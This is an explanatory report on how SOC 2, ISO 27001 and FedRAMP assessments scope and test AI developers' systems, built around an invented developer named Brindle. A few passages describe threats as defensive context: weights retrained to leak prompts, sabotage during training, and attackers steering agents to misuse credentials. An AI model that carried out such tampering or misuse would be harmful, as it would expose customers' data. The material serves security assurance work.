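# Applying SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP to AI developers and their model systems

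## What the three certifications attest and what an AI developer has to protect

SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP are schemes in which independent assessors examine how a company secures its computer systems and its customers' data. Companies that sell software over the internet relied on them long before anyone sold access to a large language model, because a bank or government department buys from hundreds of suppliers and cannot inspect each one itself, so it reads an assessor's findings instead. AI developers, which train large models and sell access to them, now sell to the same customers and answer their security questions with the same kinds of documents.

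How much a reader can learn from such a document depends on what the assessor judged, which differs between the schemes. It also depends on what the company had to protect, which is different for an AI developer than for an ordinary software firm.

### What each scheme attests

SOC 2 belongs to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and its result is an accountant's opinion. arc42's *SOC 2*, an entry in an online guide to software quality, points out that the examination produces a report and no certificate, although people often speak of "SOC 2 certification". The company first describes one of its systems and the controls in it. A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that an assessor can test, such as a quarterly review of who has access. An accounting firm then judges the controls against the Trust Services Criteria for the categories the company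 selects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period.

Most of these reports circulate only among customers and business partners, but METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has put its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) online. The accounting firm Insight Assurance concluded that METR had described its evaluation platform properly, and that the controls, as designed on August 1, 2025, gave "reasonable assurance" that METR would meet its security commitments. That opinion holds only if the controls operate effectively and Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, runs suitable controls of its own. Insight Assurance did not examine Amazon's controls. METR's description of the platform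 also excludes developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts.

ISO 27001 is the international standard for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews that a company uses to decide what to protect, choose its controls and check that they work. A certification body audits that system and issues the certificate, and an accreditation board vouches for the certification body. For example, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman Compliance, which issued Anthropic's certificate for ISO 42001, a related standard on managing AI. The certificate is short. One that EY CertifyPoint issued to Google for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, has two pages, with a list of the product areas in scope, an expiry date and an undertaking to perform surveillance audits until then. For ISO 27001, the company lists the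 reference controls it applies or excludes, and why, in a separate document called the Statement of Applicability.

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for vetting cloud services that federal agencies want to use. A service that passes now receives a FedRAMP Certification, which was called an "authorization" before the rules of June 2026. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, FedRAMP changed the term to avoid confusion with the Authorization to Operate, a separate approval from a federal agency. The same rules replaced three impact levels with four Certification Classes. Classes B, C and D roughly replace Low, Moderate and High, and Class A is a new entry level. The rules bind everyone from January 1, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), and company pages still mostly use the old names.

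A provider first needs a listing in FedRAMP's public Marketplace. It then supplies a package that agencies can reuse. Under the certification rules that FedRAMP (2026) published, the package contains an overview of the service, an account of how the service meets each relevant requirement, and a real or sample copy of the report that the provider will issue regularly afterwards. Maintaining certification in Classes C and D calls for an independent assessment at least once a year, under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* rules. FedRAMP asks the same of Class B on its newer 20x path. A Class A offering follows the expectations of the framework it builds on, which can be SOC 2 Type II.

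| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the result | An accounting firm, under AICPA standards | An accredited certification body | FedRAMP, for the US government |
| What the assessor judges | The controls of one service, as the company describes it | A management system, within a stated scope | One cloud offering |
| What the reader receives | A detailed report with restricted circulation | A short certificate, which the company may publish | A public Marketplace listing, and a package for agencies |
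| How long it lasts | Type I speaks for one date, Type II for a past period; buyers expect a new report each year | Until the expiry date, with surveillance audits before it | For as long as the provider keeps reporting and undergoes its regular assessments |

### What an AI developer has to protect

Like an ordinary software company, an AI developer holds its customers' data and the code that processes it. It also holds several things that took months and a great deal of computing to make. Its inventory of what to protect should list six items.

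- Customer prompts and outputs. These can contain anything from source code to medical histories, and they outlive the conversation. xAI's *Security* states that the company keeps requests to its API (the interface through which other software calls a model) and the responses for 30 days, in case it needs to check them for abuse.
- Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are files, if very large ones, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or bill.
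- Training data, including the ratings and worked examples that developers pay people to produce. A thief wants to copy it; a saboteur wants to alter it.
- Training code, along with the knowledge of which experiments worked. Much of this fits on a laptop, and some of it in an engineer's head.
- The serving system, meaning the machines and software that run a finished model for users. Every prompt passes through it, and it needs a working copy of the weights to answer, so a single break-in can expose both.
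- Agents, which are models that act through tools, for instance by running code or logging in to other systems. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are agents that customers buy. An agent works with somebody's passwords and permissions, and an attacker who manages to steer it can use them too.

### Whose interests the schemes serve

Customers care about their prompts and outputs, and about whether the service stays up. The developer cares about its own secrets: the weights, the training data and the code. People who have no contract with either can also be harmed, for example if a thief uses a stolen model for cyberattacks or an agent damages their systems. These interests differ most over the weights. Someone who copies only the weights takes the developer's most valuable asset and may endanger the public without touching any customer's data.

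All three schemes developed mainly around the customer's interests. This is clearest in SOC 2, because it measures a company against its own promises. Insight Assurance assessed METR against METR's "service commitments and system requirements", and the commitments METR lists include encrypting customer data, limiting access by role and running penetration tests. University of Virginia's *SOC 2* page likewise describes the scheme as assurance about a service organisation's controls over customer data. If a developer promises its customers nothing about its model weights, the accountant has little reason to test how the developer protects those weights.

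METR's report also covers secrets that belong to AI developers. One class of data METR undertakes to protect is what it learns from collaborators, such as the performance, identity or existence of unreleased models. The report includes this class because the developer is the outside party here, and METR owes it confidentiality.

FedRAMP has the same slant, as expected of a programme that protects government data. When FedRAMP (2025) began prioritising AI services, it set five criteria. One required providers to separate and protect data, and to guarantee that model information from training on a customer's data would not leave that customer's environment without permission. The other four covered demand from agencies, availability through a federal purchasing schedule, readiness for 20x, and enterprise features such as single sign-on. None mentioned the provider's own model weights.

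Of the three certifications, ISO 27001 is the least tied to customers. NVIDIA's *Security and Compliance* summarises it as a framework for protecting information assets and managing the risks to them, and model weights are an information asset. A developer can choose whether its management system covers the training cluster, where it trains models and its researchers run experiments. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* announces a public ISO 27001 certificate for a management system covering the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, all of which are services sold to customers.

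OpenAI and Anthropic make much the same distinction on their own pages. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* opens with a commitment to protect "customer and user data, models, and products", but its entries for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 name only customer services. Anthropic (2025) reports in its Transparency Hub that two-party controls, per-user access checks and multifactor authentication protect its models. It lists its outside attestations separately and does not tie those safeguards to any of them.

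The certifications do give the weights some protection. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) places both Claude for Enterprise and the Claude API in a production environment that has undergone a SOC 2 Type II assessment. Controls that keep intruders away from prompts in such an environment probably also keep them away from the copy of the weights that processes those prompts. This is a side benefit, though, and it covers only copies inside the assessed environment.

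The safety of third parties is even further from what the assessors examine, and the public can easily mistake a certification for evidence of it. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reported in April 2026 that xAI was seeking FedRAMP High for Grok Enterprise for Government, with the US Department of Agriculture as its sponsor. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution objected that authorization would undermine public trust in the government's use of AI, and pointed to Grok's biased answers. More than 30 civic groups had already urged the government to bar Grok over false, antisemitic and sexually exploitative output. xAI could plausibly satisfy all of FedRAMP High's more than 400 security controls without changing most of what Grok writes, so the certification would resolve few of the critics' complaints.

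### Who holds what at the end of 2026

The most precise public record is OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a matrix dated July 28. It lists six products as covered by SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001: ChatGPT Enterprise, the Education, Healthcare and Teachers editions, the API Platform and Codex. It does not list the consumer versions of ChatGPT or any training system. The underlying SOC 2 report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026 and omits processing integrity, one of the five SOC 2 categories. For ISO 27001, the matrix lists six products but the portal's announcement lists three, so a buyer of Codex has reason to check the certificate itself.

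OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and the API had reached FedRAMP Moderate through 20x, subject to each agency's own decision. This status applies to separate government editions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the government edition of ChatGPT supports only chat mode, and API requests must go through a designated government address. OpenAI also lists versions of its API and Codex in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for US government work, at FedRAMP High.

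Anthropic claims SOC 2 Type I and II and ISO 27001 on a page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API; it covers consumer plans elsewhere. Google Cloud publishes a list, last updated on July 16, 2026, of well over a hundred services covered by its SOC reports and ISO 27001 certificate. The list includes Gemini Enterprise, Gemini Code Assist, Generative AI on Vertex AI, and the Gemini app as a Workspace service. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists Generative AI on Vertex AI at FedRAMP High, and Google claims the same level for Gemini for Workspace. FedRAMP does not cover AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, according to Google Cloud's *Compliance certifications and security controls*.

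The smaller developers publish less. xAI says it is SOC 2 Type II compliant and refers customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement to its trust centre for further details. Mistral's *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification* states that the company has both but does not name any products.

In the table, a dash means that the company's page mentions no such result, which leaves open whether it has one.

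| Developer | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP (older level names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Type I and II; commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API | Yes; same commercial products | High for Claude for Government; Moderate in process for Claude Enterprise; none for Anthropic's own API |
| OpenAI | Type II; ChatGPT Enterprise, Education, Healthcare and Teachers, API, Codex | Yes; six products in the matrix, three in the certificate announcement | Moderate for the government editions of ChatGPT and the API; High for the API and Codex in AWS GovCloud |
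| Google Cloud | Yes; Gemini Enterprise, Gemini Code Assist, Generative AI on Vertex AI, Gemini app in Workspace | Yes; same services | High for Generative AI on Vertex AI and Gemini for Workspace |
| xAI | Type II; no products named | — | High sought for Grok Enterprise for Government |
| Mistral | Type II; no products named | Yes; no products named | — |

According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, Claude for Government runs inside a FedRAMP High environment that belongs to the software company Palantir, and the FedRAMP Marketplace lists it under Palantir's name. Agencies can also get Claude at FedRAMP High through Amazon's GovCloud or Google's Vertex AI, but Anthropic's own API offers the same models without FedRAMP status. Anthropic explains that FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and a model is a software component that runs inside one. A buyer who hears that a model "is FedRAMP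 High" therefore still has to ask whose machines it runs on.

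## Setting the scope: which of a developer's systems the assessor examines

The scope of an assessment is the set of systems, people and sites it covers. In all three schemes, the company sets the scope before any testing, and the assessor then judges whether the scheme's rules allow it. The rules give companies a lot of choice, especially AI developers, which can usually separate the services they sell from the research that produces their models.

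The rules are easier to follow with a case to apply them to. Brindle is an invented AI developer with six systems:

- A consumer chatbot. Brindle trains its models on users' conversations unless they opt out.
- A business API. It shares its serving machines with the chatbot but keeps its customers' accounts and prompts separately. Brindle's contracts promise encryption, restricted access and no training on customers' data.
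- A government environment, with its own accounts and serving machines in a separate region of Brindle's cloud host.
- A research training cluster, which Brindle rents from a second hosting company. Models still in development exist only here.
- A weight store, which holds the master copy of every finished model. The training cluster writes to it, the serving machines load models from it, and researchers copy models back into the cluster for further training.
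- Internal coding agents, which write and review code for all of these systems, including the scripts that install new software on the serving machines.

Brindle wants a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate for the API, and a FedRAMP Certification for the government environment.

### SOC 2: the system that the company describes

A SOC 2 examination starts from the company management's description of one system. AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025) supply the benchmarks for writing and judging that description. The glossary of AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) defines a system as infrastructure, software, people, processes and data that work together towards a business objective. The system's boundaries enclose whatever is necessary to provide the service. Where two services share machines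 or staff, their systems overlap, but each has its own boundary. Brindle can therefore describe the API and leave out the chatbot. The accountant will look at the serving machines that the two share, but not at the chatbot's accounts or stored conversations.

SOC 2 measures the company against its promises to customers, which narrows the examination further. For example, AICPA's criterion on physical access requires a company to restrict access to its facilities and protected information to authorised staff so as to meet its service commitments and system requirements. The criterion applies only to systems in scope, so the locks on a research building are relevant only if Brindle's service depends on what is inside.

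Brindle could use the same rules to bring its weights into scope. AICPA's confidentiality category can cover trade secrets and intellectual property, including information meant only for the company's own staff. Commitments can appear in contracts, service level agreements or public statements. If Brindle selected the confidentiality category, classed its weights as confidential and published a specific commitment to protect them, the accountant could test that commitment, but nothing requires Brindle to do so. It is a matter of judgement whether a general public statement about protecting "our models" already counts as a commitment. AICPA defines commitments as declarations to customers about a system's performance, and an accountant could measure little against such a vague statement.

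A description can also cover systems that customers never use directly. METR included the pipelines that build and release its software, the management of its passwords and keys, and its alerting, but excluded developers' sandboxes. By the same logic, Brindle should include its coding agents to the extent that they can change the API's code or release scripts. The scratch space where an agent tries out code that never reaches customers looks more like one of METR's sandboxes, so Brindle could probably exclude it.

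Scope also changes from one report to the next. For example, OpenAI's SOC 2 report for the first half of 2025 did not yet cover Codex or the healthcare and teachers' editions of ChatGPT.

### Suppliers: inclusion and carve-out

Like most AI developers, Brindle runs its service on another company's machines. Accountants call a supplier that operates part of the described system a subservice organization. Management chooses between two ways of treating it, according to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022).

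With the inclusive method, the description also covers the supplier's services and controls. The accountant tests those controls and reports the results with the company's own. With the carve-out method, the description gives only the types of control that the company assumes the supplier has, and the accountant does not test them. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that the accountant must still judge whether the company monitors the supplier appropriately. According to the audit firm Schellman, a company must disclose the supplier's services under either method, and if it chooses the inclusive method, it may have to answer to its customers for failures in the supplier's controls.

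METR carved out Amazon Web Services, which handles the platform's physical security and destroys its old hardware. METR is responsible for reviewing Amazon's attestation reports and analysing the risk at least once a year. METR also lists OpenAI, GitHub and Hugging Face (a site for sharing models and datasets) among the software it uses, but it names only Amazon as a subservice organization. A supplier counts as a subservice organization if the company needs the supplier's controls to keep its own commitments, and management again makes the first judgement.

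Brindle can reasonably carve out its main cloud host. Large hosts have their own SOC 2 reports, which customers can request, and few hosts would let every tenant's accountant test their data centres. But the second hosting company runs only the training cluster, which lies outside the described system, so on a natural reading Brindle has no reason to name it. A customer would learn that the API depends on a carved-out host, but not that another company holds Brindle's unreleased models.

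### ISO 27001: the scope statement

In ISO 27001, clause 4.3 governs the scope of the management system. According to the wording reproduced in High Table's *ISO 27001 Clause 4.3*, the company "shall determine the boundaries and applicability" of that system and must document the result. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, says the company must consider the internal and external issues it faces, the requirements on it, and the "interfaces and dependencies" between its own activities and those of other organisations. An interface is a point where something enters or leaves the scope, such as the connection through which a new model arrives. A dependency is something that the part in scope needs from outside to work.

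The clause does not require any particular asset to be in scope. Brindle could certify the whole company, including the training cluster, or only the team and machines behind the API. If it chooses the API alone, the weight store and the training cluster become dependencies of the API. Read literally, the clause concerns dependencies on other organisations, such as the cloud host. Treating Brindle's research division as an outside supplier is an interpretation, though a sensible one, because the API team has nothing to sell without the researchers' models. An auditor who takes this view would expect Brindle to have considered how models reach the API and what could go wrong on the way, but this is much less than examining how the researchers protect their own copies.

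OpenAI's ISO 27001 certification covers only its API and business products, but the company describes its AI management system under ISO 42001 as also covering consumer products and the models themselves. The broader ISO 42001 scope does not make up for the limits of the ISO 27001 certification, because the two standards set requirements for different things. Still, a developer can evidently choose to include its models in a certified management system.

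### FedRAMP: the Minimum Assessment Scope

FedRAMP gives the company the least freedom to choose the scope. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include every information resource that is likely to handle federal customer data. It also brings in any resource that is "likely to impact" such data in the service by exposing it, altering it or making it unavailable. The provider applies this test itself and documents the result in its certification package. The rule has applied since July 4, 2026 to services seeking a first certification on the 20x path. It applies from January 1, 2027 to new applicants on Rev5, the older path, which relies mainly on documented plans. Services that already hold a certification must also follow it from that date, but they have a grace period until their next independent assessment.

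What falls in scope depends heavily on the defined terms. FedRAMP (2026) defines federal customer data as anything an agency or its users supply to the service for processing or storage. The definition excludes account information, as well as usage statistics and telemetry that the provider generates. To "handle" data means to do anything with it. "Likely" means "a reasonable degree of probability based on context", which leaves room for argument. An information resource can be a server, a piece of code, a policy or an employee, so a support engineer who can read an agency's prompts is in scope along with the machine that stores them.

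FedRAMP treats suppliers differently from SOC 2. For each third-party resource that meets the test, it requires the provider to document how it uses and configures the resource, why it needs it, and how it limits possible harm to federal customer data. Under an earlier draft, FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025), if a supplier had its own FedRAMP status, only the provider's configuration and use of the supplier's service would be in scope. Otherwise, every aspect of the service that met the test would be in scope.

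FedRAMP has also changed the wording of the test in a way that could affect AI developers. Its January 2025 draft, *RFC-0004 Boundary Policy*, covered services that "directly impact" federal information and gave development environments as an example of what might stay outside the boundary. By April FedRAMP had replaced "directly" with "likely", and the 2026 rule keeps that word. A training cluster seldom affects an agency's data directly, but sabotage there could plausibly affect it months later through a model the agency uses. The newer wording makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

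Brindle's government environment is plainly in scope. The chatbot and the business API are out of scope unless the government environment relies on them for something like signing users in. The coding agents are harder to place. An agent that can change the government environment's code or release scripts is likely to affect the data there. The January 2025 draft would have barred any system outside the boundary from changing the boundary's security without the data owners' approval. Brindle might keep its agents out of scope by letting them only propose changes, which a person inside the environment then reviews and installs. How well this works depends on how carefully that person reviews the changes.

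### The three tests side by side

The table applies each scheme to the assessment Brindle wants from it. A dagger (†) marks an answer that rests on interpretation. The others follow from the published wording or from a choice the scheme leaves to Brindle.

| Brindle's system | SOC 2 report on the API | ISO 27001 certificate for the API | FedRAMP Certification of the government environment |
|---|---|---|---|
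| Consumer chatbot | Out by choice, apart from the machines it shares with the API | Out by choice, with the same exception† | Out: no agency data reaches it |
| Business API | In: it is the described system | In: Brindle names it in the scope statement | Out, unless the government environment relies on it† |
| Government environment | Out by choice: Brindle could describe it as part of the system | Out by choice | In: it handles agency data |
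| Research training cluster | Out: the API can run without it, and it receives no API customer's data† | Out by choice, but Brindle should consider it as a dependency† | Arguable: it handles no agency data, but sabotage there could reach the service† |
| Weight store (master copies) | Arguable: the API needs it for each new model, but not between releases† | Arguable: Brindle can leave it out but should consider it as a dependency† | Arguable: it depends on whether the environment checks each model before loading it† |
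| Weights on the serving machines | In: the API cannot answer without them† | In, as part of the service† | In, for the government copy: tampering could expose or corrupt agency data† |
| Weights in the research cluster | Out: no customer's data depends on this copy† | Out by choice | Out: theft of this copy leaves agency data untouched† |
| Internal coding agents | In, as far as they can change the API† | In, as far as they can change the API† | In, if they can change the government environment; arguable if they only propose changes† |

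Most of the daggers are in the rows on weights, training and agents. FedRAMP's published test does not mention any of the three, and the SOC 2 criteria and ISO clause 4.3 are general rules that apply to a payroll company as much as to an AI developer. The first developers and assessors to apply them to models have to work out the answers themselves, so two competent assessors could disagree.

### The weight store and its copies

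The copy of the model weights on the serving machines is the easiest to place in scope. An attacker who can alter it could retrain the model to leak parts of a prompt through a web request or to corrupt the documents it edits for users. Either would harm customer data, so an assessor has good reason to examine who can change the files.

Tampering that only makes the model's answers worse is harder to fit into FedRAMP's test, because the definition of federal customer data covers what an agency supplies to the service, and the service supplies the answers. Once a user saves an answer or continues the conversation, the answer goes back into the service and arguably becomes federal customer data, though a provider that wanted a narrow scope could dispute this.

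The weight store is one step further back, and whether it is in scope depends on how Brindle built the connection. Suppose that Brindle cryptographically signs every finished model and that the government environment will not load a file whose signature does not match. Someone who altered a model in the store could then at most delay a release, so Brindle can reasonably leave the store out. Without the check, an altered model would spread to every serving machine at the next release, so the store belongs in scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) includes signing and validating weights before deployment among the items that auditors should verify.

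A signature proves only that nobody has changed the model file since Brindle signed it. If a saboteur corrupts the model during training, Brindle will sign a harmful model and the signature will be valid. Whether the training cluster is "likely to impact" agency data therefore depends on how probable such sabotage is, and an assessor could defend either answer.

If someone steals a copy of the weights from the research cluster, Brindle still keeps every promise in its API contracts, and federal customer data stays confidential. The main exception is a model that has learned from customers' data and can reproduce some of it, because a stolen copy also exposes that data. The January 2025 draft addressed a related problem. It would have required an agency to opt in before a provider reused the agency's information for shared purposes, and it expressly applied this requirement to machine learning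 models trained on that information.

Suppose that Brindle is six months into training its next model. The weights are only in the research cluster, because no finished version has reached the store and no customer has used one. They are probably the most valuable thing the company owns. Brindle passes all three assessments. The accountant's opinion on the API is accurate, the ISO certificate correctly states its scope, and the government environment's FedRAMP Certification is justified. None of the assessors had any reason to enter the cluster, so a thief could take the new model the following week without any assessor having made a mistake.

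### The case for narrow scopes

FedRAMP gave a serious justification for narrow scopes in its January 2025 draft. Including ancillary services burdens providers, assessors and agencies. It may also weaken security, because people spread their effort over systems that pose negligible risk to federal information instead of concentrating it on the ones that matter.

The argument applies fairly strongly to AI developers. Researchers constantly install experimental software and change configurations. A control that suits a customer-facing service, such as formal approval of every change, would either slow them down badly or produce a long list of exceptions that don't matter to API customers. Narrow scopes also make reports easier to compare. A bank choosing between two APIs learns more from reports on those APIs than from reports on whole companies whose research divisions have little in common.

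This argument is convincing for customers' data. It does not apply to the weights, because the "negligible risk" in FedRAMP's argument is risk to federal information. A training cluster can pose almost no risk to federal information and still be where a theft would do the most damage. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore tells auditors to confirm that a model provider's independent assessments cover its training environments and data pipelines as well as its deployment infrastructure. But this is guidance, and a developer that ignores it can still obtain all three certifications.

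A developer can also choose a scope between the API alone and the entire company. AICPA allows accountants to apply its criteria to a particular type of information, wherever the company keeps it. One way to do this is through a SOC for Cybersecurity examination, which is less common than SOC 2 and normally covers a company's whole programme for managing security risk. Management is responsible for every control in that programme, including those that suppliers perform, so it cannot carve out a hosting provider. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* describes the resulting report as suitable for general use.

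Brindle could commission such an examination for its model weights alone. The accountant would follow them from the training cluster through the store to the serving machines, at both hosting companies. For its government customers, Brindle could add material about the cluster in a supplement to its FedRAMP package, as long as it clearly marked the cluster as uncertified. Neither step would require Brindle to put its whole research operation through a SOC 2 examination.

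## SOC 2: how an accountant examines an AI developer's controls

Once a company has set the scope, work on its SOC 2 Type II report can begin. Wisnieski (2026) stresses in *SOC 2 Isn’t A Software Feature, It’s An Independent Attestation* that only a licensed accounting firm with no stake in the company can issue the report. Software can gather much of the evidence, but an accountant has to judge it.

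Besides the Trust Services Criteria, the accountant follows the AICPA's attestation standards, which govern how to plan the work, collect evidence and report. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*, section AT-C 105 of these standards applies to every attestation engagement, and section AT-C 205 adds the requirements for an examination.

### Before the testing: categories, description and assertion

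Brindle, the invented developer from the previous section, has decided to cover its business API in the report, and its management must now choose the categories. Every examination includes security. Tevora, a security consultancy, explains that the choice of the other four depends on the company's services, its commitments and its customers' needs. Security and confidentiality best fit the promises in Brindle's contracts. Availability would make sense if Brindle guaranteed a level of uptime. If Brindle leaves a category out, the accountant gives no view on it and does not count the omission against the company.

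Management then writes the description of the system and signs an assertion, a written statement that the description is accurate, that the controls were suitably designed and, for Type II, that they operated effectively throughout the period. The accountant gives an opinion on these claims. SOC 2's predecessor, a 1992 standard called SAS 70, did not require an assertion and had no fixed criteria. Zeltser, in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, credits the assertion with making companies formally accountable for the claims in the report.

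Brindle also has to assess the risks that could stop it from keeping its promises. The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) lists changes in processing volume and new technologies among the sources of such risks, and both are common at AI developers. Brindle's list might include an engineer who reads customers' prompts without a reason, or a faulty script that copies those prompts into a training set. The accountant makes a separate risk assessment to decide where to test most thoroughly.

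### The nine groups of common criteria

The security category consists of 33 "common criteria" in nine groups, CC1 to CC9. Each of the other categories adds its own criteria, from two for confidentiality to 18 for privacy.

| Group | What it covers | Example from Brindle's API |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 Control environment | Integrity, oversight by the board, clear responsibilities, competent staff | A named executive answers to the board for the API's security |
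| CC2 Communication and information | Whether staff and customers have the information they need about controls | Brindle keeps an inventory of its serving machines and tells customers how to report a leak |
| CC3 Risk assessment | Threats to the company's objectives, including fraud and the effects of change | Brindle reviews its risks before it lets the model run code for customers |
| CC4 Monitoring activities | Whether the company checks its own controls and repairs them | An internal reviewer confirms that managers carried out their access reviews |
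| CC5 Control activities | The choice of controls, and the policies that put them into practice | A written policy states who may approve access |
| CC6 Logical and physical access | Who can reach systems, data and buildings | Engineers need approval to log in to a model server |
| CC7 System operations | Finding weaknesses and incidents, responding and recovering | An alarm goes off when someone copies a very large file from a model server |
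| CC8 Change management | Approval and testing of changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures | A second engineer tests and approves new serving code before release |
| CC9 Risk mitigation | Disruptions to the business, and suppliers | Brindle reads its cloud host's SOC 2 report every year |

CC1 to CC5 come from a general framework for internal control published by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). The accounting firm Baker Tilly describes this framework as the foundation of the Trust Services Criteria, and companies also use it for controls over their financial reporting. AICPA added CC6 to CC9 to deal with technology. TSCPA's *Considering Recent COSO Guidance* discusses COSO's 2026 publication on internal control over generative AI. That publication is not part of the Trust Services Criteria, but an accountant may find it useful in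 applying CC1 to CC5 to a developer.

### Criteria and points of focus

AICPA lists several "points of focus" under each criterion, but only the criteria are binding. If Brindle's controls fail to meet a criterion in any material respect, the accountant has to report the failure in the opinion. The points of focus are considerations that may help in deciding whether the company has met the criterion. AICPA provides them because applying the criteria to a real company requires judgement. AAFCPAs (2023), another accounting firm, says the points of focus are not criteria, and Baker Tilly says a company's controls need not address every one.

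For example, criterion CC6.2 requires a company to authorise users before it gives them credentials. Its points of focus include having the asset's owner approve access and periodically reviewing who still has it. Brindle could skip the owner's approval and let software grant access according to each engineer's job. The accountant would then assess whether this method serves the same purpose as the owner's approval.

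In practice, the points of focus matter more than their status suggests. AICPA revised them in 2022 without changing the criteria, but EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned that companies might still need to change their controls and disclosures. If a company ignores a relevant point of focus, the accountant will want to know why, and adding a control is often easier than justifying its absence.

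Each company writes its own controls, because neither the criteria nor the points of focus prescribe particular ones. This suits a field as varied as software, but Zeltser points out that it gives companies a reason to prefer controls that will produce favourable evidence. For example, Brindle could promise to review access every week or every year, and the yearly schedule is much easier to keep without a lapse.

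### One control, from criterion to test

Brindle's process for approving access to its production model servers is an example of a control. An engineer who has access without needing it could read customers' prompts or copy the model weights.

The other relevant criterion, CC6.3, requires a company to base access on people's roles and to consider least privilege (giving people no more access than their work needs) and segregation of duties (ensuring that no one person controls a sensitive process from start to finish). To meet CC6.2 and CC6.3, Brindle writes a control that requires the serving team's manager to approve each request for administrator access to a production model server before the system grants it, and forbids anyone from approving their own request.

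The accountant first examines the design, commonly by following one request from the engineer's ticket to the first login and looking for ways around the procedure. Suppose Brindle keeps an emergency account with a shared password so that engineers on night duty can repair a broken server without waking the manager. The approval control then cannot meet the criteria alone, however carefully the manager handles the tickets. Brindle needs another control, such as a review the next morning of everything anyone did through the emergency account. A Type I examination, like METR's, stops after assessing the design and checking that the controls exist.

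For Type II, the accountant also tests how the controls operated over a period, often six or twelve months. OpenAI's latest report covers twelve. A short period leaves little to test in controls that seldom run. A quarterly access review, for example, happens only once in three months. With a long period, some of the models that the controls protected may no longer be in use by the time a customer reads the report, because an AI developer like Brindle may replace its models every few months.

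The accountant has four ways to test the approval control:

- Inquiry: the accountant asks the manager how requests arrive and what would lead to a refusal.
- Observation: the accountant watches an engineer without approval try to log in, and sees whether the server refuses.
- Inspection: the accountant reads the tickets behind a sample of access grants and compares the time of each approval with the time at which access began.
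- Re-performance: the accountant carries out the control independently, for example by checking a request against the staff list and the access policy to see whether it deserved approval.

Inquiry alone cannot show that a control worked, because a manager can sincerely describe a procedure the team no longer follows. Observation covers only the time the accountant is watching. Most of the evidence about the rest of the period therefore comes from inspection, with some re-performance where the accountant wants to know whether approvals were sensible as well as on time.

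It is better for the accountant to sample from the servers' own record of new permissions and look for a ticket behind each one. If the sample comes from a list of approved tickets supplied by Brindle, every item has an approval, and the test cannot find an engineer who got access without a ticket. Testing approvals does not show what Brindle's coding agents did with their access, though. An agent's account may appear once in the servers' record, with a valid approval, and then log in thousands of times.

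### What a sample can show

Suppose that Brindle granted access 3,000 times during the period and that 60 of those grants, or 2%, had faulty approvals. The accountant picks some grants at random. Each pick has a 98% chance of being sound, so the chance that a sample of *n* grants contains no faulty one is about 0.98ⁿ. (The formula treats the picks as independent, which is close enough when the sample is a small part of the whole.)

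If 2% of grants have faulty approvals, an accountant who tests 25 grants has about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of finding none of the faulty ones. Testing 60 lowers that chance to about 30%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the accountant would need to test about 149. These sample sizes are illustrative, not AICPA requirements.

If 11% of the approvals had been faulty, a random sample of 25 would still contain no faulty ones about one time in twenty. A sample of 25 with no faults is therefore good evidence that a control does not fail a third of the time, but weak evidence that it does not fail a few times in a hundred.

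Sampling suits the accountant's purpose, which is to judge whether a control works reliably enough to meet the criterion. For many controls, an error rate of 2% does little harm. The same rate is more dangerous for access to model weights, because a thief needs only one wrong approval.

A random sample also gives every grant the same chance of being tested. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 let an engineer copy a complete model. A random sample of 25 then has about a 78% chance of including none of them (0.99²⁵). An accountant who understands the system can separate these 30 and test every one, which takes little longer than testing the original sample. A customer may not be able to tell whether the accountant did this, since reports often give sample sizes only where the accountant found an exception.

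Automation could remove part of the problem. Forvis Mazars' *AI in SOC Examinations* (2026) lists population testing, in which software checks every item instead of a sample, among the ways to make evidence more reliable. At Brindle, a script could compare all 3,000 grants with their tickets and find every missing, late or self-approved ticket. It would be less able to detect a manager who approved every request within seconds without reading it, because those approvals look the same in the log as careful ones.

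### Exceptions and the opinion

Suppose that in one of the 25 tickets, the manager approved the request two days after the engineer received access. The accountant lists this as an exception in the report, beside the test that found it. Brindle may add a response, for example that it has since changed the software to block early access, but the accountant normally doesn't test that response.

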